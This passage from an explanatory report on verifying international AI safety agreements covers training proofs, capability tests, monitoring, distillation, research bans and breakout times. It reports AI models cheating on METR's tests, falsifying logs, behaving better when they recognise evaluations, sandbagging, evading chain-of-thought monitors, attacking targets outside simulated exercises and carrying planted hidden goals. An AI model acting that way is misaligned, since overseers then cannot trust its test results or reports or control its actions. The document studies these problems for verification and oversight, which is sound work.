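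However, a more capable inspector would need more freedom. To investigate code properly, it might have to run programs and design its own experiments, which would make it more like the agents that exceeded their scope. It could do this work inside the sealed room, as long as it could not control the device that releases the answer or the equipment that wipes its memory.

The inspector could still give the wrong answer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists sabotage by the reviewing AI among the difficulties, alongside manipulation and lack of skill. If the inspector reports a violation and identifies the code, people or ordinary software can check whether it is right, but if it reports that 100,000 changes are all compliant, they would have to redo much of the work to check. AI inspectors could therefore be useful for finding suspicious material well before rivals could safely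 rely on them to rule out a violation.

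## Does proof of how a model was trained show that it is safe?

Re-running parts of a training run can show that a developer trained a model as it declared. What most people want from an AI agreement, though, is some assurance about what the model will do afterwards. It helps to separate three claims:

- the process was as declared, meaning that the developer used the stated data, code and compute;
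- the model has a measured property, such as a certain score on a certain test;
- the model will behave safely in use.

A developer could prove how a model was trained and that it has a required property, and the model could still be unsafe in use. Suppose two governments agree on rules for a model that will write and repair software inside companies. The laboratory may use at most 10^25 FLOP and only agreed training data. The finished model must also complete 1,000 test tasks without disabling a security safeguard to finish them. The laboratory obeys every rule. The verifier re-runs enough of the training to trust the records, and an enclave runs the test and reports that the model disabled a safeguard in 0 of the 1,000 tasks.

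During training, however, the grading software could penalise the model for disabling a safeguard only when it detected this, so the model learned to leave safeguards alone when someone seemed likely to check. It leaves them alone in all 1,000 test tasks because those tasks look like tests. In a company's ordinary systems, where there is little sign of anyone checking, it disables a safeguard in one task out of 200, even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

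A longer test of the same kind wouldn't help. If the 1,000 tasks had been a random sample of the company's real work, and the model couldn't tell the test from real work, a model that misbehaves once in 200 tasks would have had only a 0.7% chance of a perfect score. The enclave proves that the model got the score, but not that the test resembles the work.

### Why agreements count compute

The main reason to limit training compute in a safety agreement is that a verifier can measure it, even though such a limit concerns only the training process. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify, and that the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything about them to another party. Compute is also loosely related to danger, since larger training runs have tended to produce more capable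 models, which can do more harm if something goes wrong.

Scher and Thiergart say that the size of a training run is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk. A compute limit can stop a large but harmless project and permit a small but dangerous one. They warn that agreements may later have to cover inference and post-training, the further training that turns a model already trained on large amounts of text into a useful assistant.

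Ideally, they would require frontier developers to follow an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They use compute thresholds instead because they think AI safety is too poorly understood for such a rule to be easy to discuss. Their appendix sketches how this rule might work. A developer would submit its plans for training, testing and safeguards, an international body would approve or reject the case, and a verifier would check that the developer kept to it.

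Citing earlier work, Scher and Thiergart expect a safety case to use four kinds of argument:

- inability: the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe;
- control: safeguards around the model would prevent one;
- trustworthiness: the model could cause one but will behave well;
- deference: trustworthy AI advisers say that the model is safe.

Deference works only if someone has already shown that the advisers are trustworthy, which is the same problem. Tests published since 2025 give some idea of how well developers could support the other three.

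### Inability and the scoring of a test

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability with a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test contains over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

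In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

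| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

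Suppose an agreement restricted models with a time horizon above 50 hours. An enclave could prove that the test software had produced any of the three figures, and the two governments could still disagree about whether the model was over the limit. Choosing a scoring rule in advance would settle the legal question, but they still wouldn't know whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly.

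METR did reach a conclusion about danger, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. But it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. This seems a reasonable expert judgement, but a cryptographic proof could not replace it.

It is also hard to prove that a model can't do something, for a more general reason. Success at a task shows that the model can do it, but failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or tools, or that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

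### Trustworthiness and models that recognise tests

The imagined coding model behaved well because its tasks looked like tests, and there is some evidence that real models do this too. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to follow written rules against deception and covert action. Apollo then tried the models on 26 tests that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

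Part of this improvement could be due to the models recognising the tests. In their written reasoning, both models mentioned being evaluated more often than before. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Further experiments on o3 showed that reasoning about being evaluated caused it to take fewer covert actions.

The researchers also compared an early and a late version of a model from one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training, yet the share of samples in which the model said it was in an evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. A verifier with a perfect record of that run would have found no step designed to teach the model to recognise tests.

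In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI reported that the run was part of o3's original training. The model never described a capability test as a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), so it was not simply calling every test an alignment test. But it did reason more about how tasks were graded or monitored, on both capability and alignment tests.

One of the alignment tests gave the model a chance to falsify a log. A late version from the training run misbehaved in 95.2% of samples, compared with 0.7% for the released o3. Reasoning about grading and monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the monitors. A proof that the rate was 0.7% would be valid in either case, so it could not show which explanation was correct.

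Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models often pass too. Suppose a verifier initially thinks a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and that safe models always pass. If only 1% of unsafe models would pass, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.25%. If 90% of unsafe models would recognise the test and act safely during it, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%.

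The problem had grown by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo, which had three days to test a near-final version. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, mentioned being in an evaluation. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.

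OpenAI has better evidence from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks based on its staff's past work. Its monitoring software raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer than Sol when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated. Astra is therefore less likely to have done better only because it recognised tests, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The software also relied partly on the models' written reasoning to judge misbehaviour, and Astra's reasoning had become less informative. The review *GPT-6 Astra*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating some of Astra's better behaviour as good news rather than a warning sign.

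A small change in the instructions can also change a measured property. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The exercises involved no real systems, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it may not behave the same way in a real company.

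### Control and the reading of a model's reasoning

A developer that can't show that a model is trustworthy might still argue that it would catch the model misbehaving. Much of this argument rests on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text as well as the model's actions. The text matters most when the actions are ambiguous. For example, a model's actions alone may not show whether it did badly at safety research because it was unable to do better or because it deliberately underperformed.

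OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra often wrote less, or almost nothing. Most of the difference disappeared when both models' chains of thought were long and of similar length, though some remained on a few tests. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, but one that saw everything generally did worse.

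Astra could also do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only the model's actions to check. When researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide useful reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also stresses that these failures came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade the monitor, and it expects that monitors could catch many highly destructive actions from the actions alone.

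This is still a serious problem for a safety case built on monitoring. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". OpenAI is looking at alternatives, including methods that read a model's internal values directly. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts feared that Astra's design would encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning people can't read at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its own chain of thought, but it was still investigating what did.

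### Blind audits

Researchers can test whether auditors would notice a dangerous model by deliberately training one and giving it to them. Apollo and OpenAI trained a version of o4-mini with a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. Their anti-deception training largely suppressed the goal, but further testing still found cases where the model acted on it. Unlike real auditors, however, the testers knew what they were looking for.

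In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the software that grades AI answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

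This is encouraging for verification because it suggests that access to the training process can help auditors find a flaw they would otherwise miss. But three successes out of three are weak statistical evidence. At 95% confidence, they are compatible with a method that misses up to 63% of such flaws.

Results were worse in a harder exercise, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell which. Giving the models a little extra training on a correct example recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging.

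Both exercises used flaws that researchers had planted. A flaw that arises on its own during months of training might be easier or harder to find, and nobody yet has a set of known cases for comparison.

### What a verified process adds

Proof of the training process is still useful. It can, for example, rule out steps known to be dangerous. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to conceal its intentions instead of changing them. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such penalties. An agreement could forbid them, and a verifier could look for them in the training code.

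Such a rule has limits. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, but the model's chain of thought still became less informative. A developer can also end up close to the forbidden practice through a series of innocent steps. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes a developer that notices alarming reasoning and adds training examples with nicer reasoning. If the developer does this often enough, the effect is hard to distinguish from penalising the reasoning directly. A verifier would need a record of the developer's decisions and the reasons for them, as well as the data and code, to notice the pattern.

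Verification can also show whether the model people use is the one that passed a test. Comparing fingerprints of the weights does only part of this. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) points out that one model can underpin many systems with different risks, depending on the filters, data and software around it. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases. With added written instructions on when to ask for permission, the figure was 8.0%. The weights were the same in both cases, so a useful check would have to cover the instructions too.

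Verifiers can recheck old training records as methods improve, and these records may also reveal what a finished model hides. Apollo argues that a model might show signs of a hidden goal partway through training and then learn to conceal them before release. Testing only the final model would miss these signs, but an auditor with copies from earlier in training might find them. In the log test, a late training version reasoned openly about monitoring far more often than the released o3 did, which is consistent with Apollo's argument but doesn't confirm it.

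Apollo proposes that outside assessors test these earlier copies, inspect the training data and review the developer's decisions, then report only their conclusion. This is a form of structured transparency, but the human assessors would remember the developer's secrets. Apollo concedes that it isn't clear how to test for a stable hidden goal, even with perfect access, because nobody has yet seen a model develop one in ordinary training. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it intends to offer these assessments itself. But METR also thinks that checking whether models are merely getting better at evading monitors would require deep access to a developer's internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that can withstand deception.

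Verification could show whether a developer had followed its approved safety case. A developer might have good reasons to depart from the case, such as expensive monitoring, or a case that covers using the model for AI research but not for running a profitable drug company. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of the training, testing the model in enclaves and keeping the weights in a few secure data centres, where a verifier could confirm that the promised filters were working. They think this would probably succeed if the technology matured. Experts would still have to judge whether the safety case's argument was sound.

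### Which claims are provable

The table sorts the main safety-relevant claims by what a developer could prove to an outsider. "Now" means the developer could prove the claim today if both parties cooperate and accept current hardware.

| Claim | Can a developer prove it? | What would change that? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This model got this score on this test | Yes, now | For rival states, hardware that survives their attacks |
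| The model in use is the one that passed | Partly, by checking samples of its answers | A successful trial in a full-size data centre, covering instructions and filters as well as weights |
| The developer avoided a specific forbidden training step | Partly, by re-running segments, though small additions are easy to miss | The same checks working on the largest models |
| The model can't do a certain dangerous task | No, failure on a test is only evidence | A method that reliably brings out abilities a model has learned to hide |
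| A monitor would catch the model misbehaving | No, except perhaps for conspicuous actions | Low miss rates against models that are trying to evade it |
| The model will behave in use as it did in tests | No | A method that tells good behaviour from behaviour that depends on being watched |

The last three depend on unsolved science. Blind audits would probably help with them, but better cryptography would not. If auditors examined a mix of sound and flawed models without knowing which were which, and found the flaw in all 59 flawed ones, they could say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of flaws of that kind. They would also have to clear nearly all the sound models. The result would be far more convincing if some of the flaws had arisen in ordinary training and some of the models could detect an audit.

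## What AI development would the checks miss?

Checks on chips work best for computations that use many chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips outside the monitored data centres. AI can still advance below those limits in several ways.

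| Source of progress | What it needs | Trace it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New algorithms | People or AI systems with good ideas | Notes, messages and code, and later an unfamiliar method in a large training run |
| Small experiments | A few chips for hours or days | Chip use that resembles many other small jobs |
| Better training data | People or models to write and select it | The data itself, if a verifier can examine the training records |
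| Imitation of a stronger model | Many of that model's answers, and some training | Unusual account activity, and similarities between the two models |
| Better tools around an existing model | Programmers | Code, and a change in how the model is used |

### How much can a small laboratory discover?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 advances in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, that were used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of these advances with no more than eight H100 GPUs. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s running at 40% of capacity could perform in under two hours.

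Nine of the 36 advances took almost no FLOP, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a limit on chips could have stopped it even though a limit on FLOP would not have.

Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully. The requirements are also rising. If the trend continues, the typical advance in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Excluding advances that take almost no FLOP, it will also need about 10^24 FLOP, which sixteen H100s would take about five years to supply.

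Small experiments can also give a poor estimate of an algorithm's value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A small laboratory would therefore have seen that the transformer was better, but not by how much. It might have completely missed a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, because the old and new rules give similar results at small scale. The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, so applying their results to much larger models is an extrapolation.

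### Data and tools

Better data can improve a model without any new algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an agreement could limit how much AI-written text developers train on, which models may write it, or which subjects it covers. A verifier with reliable training records could check these limits, perhaps using software that detects AI-written text. Defining which improvements in data are forbidden would be much harder, because a well-chosen set of mathematics problems looks much like any other set.

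Tools are even harder to detect by checking the model itself. A programmer might write software that lets a model search files, run code and try a problem ten times before choosing an answer. The weights don't change, so recomputation would correctly show that the declared model was running. The verifier might notice longer requests or more requests per task, but ordinary customers could produce the same pattern.

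Outside testers could look for unexplained gains in a model's capabilities, if they had the same tools as the developer. Such a gain would justify investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, because researchers can't yet reliably predict capabilities from training inputs. A developer could also withhold its best system from the testers.

### Imitating a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Leading companies routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of similar conduct and said the Chinese government was probably aware of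 it (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Anthropic and the American agencies are parties to the dispute too. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, also found that distilling American models had spread into industry. According to the article, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

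The training can still take fairly little compute. Suppose a developer collects 10 billion tokens of answers and trains an existing model with 30 billion weights on them. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. This is less than a fifth of the draft treaty's threshold for approval, and 16 H100s at 40% of capacity could do it in a little over three days.

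The company that owns the stronger model has a better chance of noticing that another developer is copying it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. But imitators can spread their requests across many accounts and resellers. They also buy logs of other people's conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Those conversations came from customers with ordinary accounts, whose use may never have looked suspicious.

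A verifier might instead test the finished model. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some small models on a stronger model's reasoning and others only on reference answers. They measured how well each one predicted the stronger model's reasoning, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The test caught every suspect model trained on the stronger model's reasoning, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The study was preliminary and its suspect models had only 3 billion weights. Training comparison models for a leading system could cost far more.

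The owner can also watermark its model's answers with a hidden statistical pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model trained on watermarked answers retains traces of the pattern. Both methods require access to the suspect model, so they can't expose one that a government keeps secret.

### Restricting the research itself

Because limits on compute would leave so much progress possible, the draft treaty would also ban some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers how governments could check such a ban, without settling exactly what it should cover. Possible targets include research into more capable general AI, the design of better AI chips, and ways to train models on scattered chips, which would make the treaty itself harder to verify. The likely violators range from secret government projects to known companies and academics working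 on their own. The paper lists 28 measures in four groups:

- To find secret projects, governments would rely on informants, intelligence agencies, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. The model for the warrants is the challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty, which no country has yet used.
- Laboratories capable of banned work would register research plans, keep records and accept monitoring software on staff computers. Some would have full-time auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978.
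- On declared chips, inspectors would review training code, training data and what people ask AI models to do.
- Governments would also try to prevent the development and spread of models that can do AI research. For example, they might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data.

The paper's main reasons for hope are that researchers need compute to test ideas and that few people can advance the frontier. It also predicts that AI systems will take over much of the research, which could make verification easier in some ways and harder in others.

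Barnett's results only partly support the argument from compute. A cheat could develop many ideas on eight H100s, and according to the paper, no known method could reliably find clusters that small. The cheat would need more chips to learn which ideas worked at scale, since people in the industry report that many don't. It could use monitored chips and risk an inspector recognising the new method, or build a larger hidden data centre. A government might manage to build one, but a lone academic probably couldn't. The argument also assumes that AI will keep depending on today's methods. The draft treaty's designers warn that a different approach might need far less compute, and that their agreement wouldn't be robust to it.

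The number of people who matter is uncertain, but the paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate. It guesses that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, mainly because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. If 30,000 people had worked on the frontier, 1% would be 300, about as many as OpenAI credited for GPT-4. Scattered individuals might achieve little, but a government could bring 300 chosen people together and protect them from prosecution.

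Watching everyone with the right skills would also produce false leads. If a lie detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest people, interviewing 30,000 researchers once would put about 1,500 of them under suspicion. The paper lists lie detection as one of its measures but notes that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

### When AI does the research

Automation would weaken the argument that relies on skilled people being scarce, because a secret project could replace most of its staff with copies of a model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes AI systems as much harder to detect than human researchers. However, closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person, which is an advantage for verifiers.

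However, an automated laboratory might need very few chips. Cankaya and colleagues assumed that each chip in a large data centre would produce 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 16 H100s would produce 32,000 tokens a second, enough for 640 AI researchers to work around the clock if each wrote 50 tokens a second. The largest models would probably run more slowly, but even 64 researchers would be a substantial group, and satellites could not find a cluster that small.

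These researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if better algorithms help mainly at large scale, even a sudden leap in their quality will bring limited gains until a developer has the chips to use them. Experts disagree about how severe this bottleneck would be, and no public evidence settles the question. The answer matters for verification because a severe bottleneck would force a secret project to grow until somebody might notice it.

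The worst case for a verifier is a model that can do useful AI research on an ordinary home computer. It is unclear whether anyone could monitor such computers, and the draft treaty's designers think it would be wrong to do so. The research might leave no trace on a monitored chip unless someone used the results in a larger training run. This is one reason the designers want to stop AI development before any model can automate AI research. Once such a model exists, an agreement would have to control its use as well as new training.

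*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that developers with little compute catch up partly by benefiting from advances made elsewhere, so they would catch up more slowly if leading companies kept their methods secret. They would still catch up eventually as long as some progress continued to spread.

### Weapons and other mobile devices

Some uses of AI are easy to see but hard to regulate. Everyone can see that a country has military drones, for example, but not which decisions their software makes. Harack and colleagues consider rules for AI in weapons the politically hardest to verify, and examine several things a government might try to prove:

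- The AI can't fire the weapon. An inspector could confirm this from the hardware, but a remote automated system could still send the firing signal. That would at least keep the weapon dependent on a connection that an enemy might jam.
- The device lacks the computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy.
- The installed model is an approved one. A software update could replace it after the inspection.
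- The military used the weapon lawfully. The device could record its actions and publish commitments to the records, which the government would reveal later, perhaps years after a war.

Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so governments are unlikely to let inspectors study the hardware. Checking the installed model without revealing it would require chip features that don't yet exist. Checking records of past use wouldn't require new chip features, but people would probably have to judge whether an attack was lawful, and they would learn military secrets by doing so. Harack and colleagues found that governments were mostly discussing softer measures, under which each state interprets and applies the rules itself and outsiders see little of how it does so.

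Military data centres would be easier to monitor than weapons, but their locations may also be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest housing the chips in monitored containers whose exact positions the verifier doesn't know. This would let a verifier check the declared chips but not search for undeclared ones nearby.

### Models that are already public

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both above the limit in the draft treaty. Anyone who had saved a copy could keep a model that the treaty would prevent them from training.

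They could also modify the model, since small changes to a finished model require little compute. Harack and colleagues conclude that such changes are nearly impossible to regulate fully once the weights have spread. Monitored data centres could refuse to run unknown models, but this would be a serious restriction because many businesses use open models, and it wouldn't stop chips outside the system from running them.

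Future open models might resist modification. Researchers have had some early success in making models very expensive to retrain. But users couldn't then retrain a model to remove a danger they discovered, and testers couldn't use retraining to reveal its hidden abilities.

### Why absence is harder to prove

A government can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. To prove that it lacks one, or that no team in the country is working on one, it must give others reason to believe that nothing is left to find. Harack and colleagues call this difference an asymmetric burden of proof.

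Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret research project. One authentic set of the project's records would prove that it exists. But if a search with a 50% chance of finding such a project finds nothing, the verifier's estimate falls only to about 11%. Five such searches would all have to find nothing to bring it below 1%, and that assumes their chances of failing are independent. They may not be, because a government that can silence informants can probably also coach the people whom inspectors interview. The 50% is also a guess, since nobody knows how many projects past searches have missed.

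A verifier can narrow the search for hidden projects by counting chips, because a hidden project can use only chips that inspectors haven't accounted for. Research has no comparable total to check against. People can work on a new algorithm in their heads or on paper, and the list of permitted projects a laboratory declares doesn't limit how many others it could have.

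## Would there be time to respond to a violation?

Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation until the violator gains the forbidden capability. A warning is useful only if detection and response together take less time than that. If breakout takes 96 days and the verifier notices the violation after 60, the other side has 36 days to confirm the finding, decide what to do and do it.

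A government could break out secretly, using only chips that inspectors don't know about, or openly, by expelling the inspectors and using every chip it has. An open breakout would be obvious immediately, but it would probably go much faster than a secret one.

### The nuclear yardstick

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. It also estimates a conversion time, or how long the state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table compares these times with the IAEA's goals for how quickly it should detect a sudden diversion in states where it hasn't ruled out undeclared activity.

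| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unused compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

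The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into weapon parts. The goal for material already in metal form doesn't follow this principle, because a state could finish the parts in ten days and inspectors could still meet their goal by detecting the diversion twenty days later. The conversion times are cautious, since they assume that the state has already built its factories and tested everything else, and they leave out transport and final assembly. But the detection goals include no time for a response.

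The 2015 agreement was meant to extend Iran's breakout time from two or three months to a year, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026). Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges from 19,000 to 6,100 and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, a 98% reduction by American estimates. The Arms Control Association's *Section 3* explains that this breakout time covers only obtaining the uranium for one bomb, not the additional time needed to build it.

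The margin shrank after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began breaching it in 2019. Breakout time was down to three or four months by December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association (2021), and to a week or less by November 2024, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United Nations reimposed its sanctions only in 2025, six years after the first breaches, so a year of breakout time was far too short for that response.

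A breakout time can also shrink without a violation. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* asked whether Iran might eventually be allowed enough centrifuges to break out very quickly. It estimated that about 30,000 basic centrifuges would be enough to break out within four weeks, starting with 1,800 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.5%. According to CBS News, a US–Iran memorandum of June 2026 gives no specific figures for enriched uranium and doesn't mention centrifuges. Nobody could therefore calculate a breakout time from its terms.

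### How long would a forbidden training run take?

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. A hidden data centre has 10,000 chips, which is about the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity, together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would reach the limit in about 289 days. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach it in about 29 days.

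Better algorithms and data shorten these times because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the 10,000 chips would need 96 days after one year and 32 days after two. The table also assumes that the verifier has a 20% chance of detecting the run in any 30-day period and that the other side needs 30 days to respond.

| Hidden chips | Compute needed | Training time | Chance of a warning in time |
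| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 85% |
| 10,000, a year later | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 96 days | 39% |
| 10,000, two years later | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 32 days | 2% |
| 100,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | None |

The verifier is equally good at its job in every row. It just has less time.

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. After one year, the 10,000 chips would need 145 days for the run if the compute needed had halved, but 29 days if it had fallen tenfold. Researchers can't give one reliable figure for this rate, partly because the saving depends on scale, as the comparison of the transformer with the LSTM showed. Better chips, or more of them, would also shorten the time. If the hidden stock of chips quadrupled in the first year while the compute needed fell threefold, the run would take 24 days.

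It is also unclear what should count as a significant quantity in AI. The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium has a fairly firm basis in physics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a low limit on training because, it acknowledges, nobody knows what scale would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. A FLOP limit gives the verifier a breakout time to plan around, but a training run might produce the dangerous capability before it reaches the limit, or long after.

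### Starting close to the limit

These times assume the violator starts from nothing. A government that has just agreed to stop would still have its chips, its researchers and its latest model. If it had legally trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and could continue that training, the 10,000 chips would finish the remaining 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 58 days instead of 289.

Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium gave it a similar head start. Iran could give up that uranium by shipping it abroad, but a government giving up a model would have to delete every copy, including any it had never declared.

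*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says that if a country already has AI systems that can automate AI research, its breakout time may be very short even with little compute, so countries might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. The agenda concedes that verifying the deletion looks difficult. It also asks how secret algorithms would affect breakout times. A government could discover a method that cuts the compute needed by two-thirds, keep it off its monitored chips, and first use it in the breakout. Its rival would then be planning for a breakout time of 289 days when the true figure was 96.

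### An agreement with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how the time to respond changes during a pause. Its model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered.

Diffusion gives the leader more time than its six-month lead suggests. Suppose the gap is 60 points and the follower gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion. If the leader stops and the follower keeps up that speed, it catches up in six months. But as the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so the 8 points shrink in proportion. If diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month and initially contributes u times as much as the follower's own research, catching up takes

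ln(1 + u) / δ months.

Here δ is 8/60 and u is 4, so it takes about 12 months. Gan's full model also starts at 12 months, and 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

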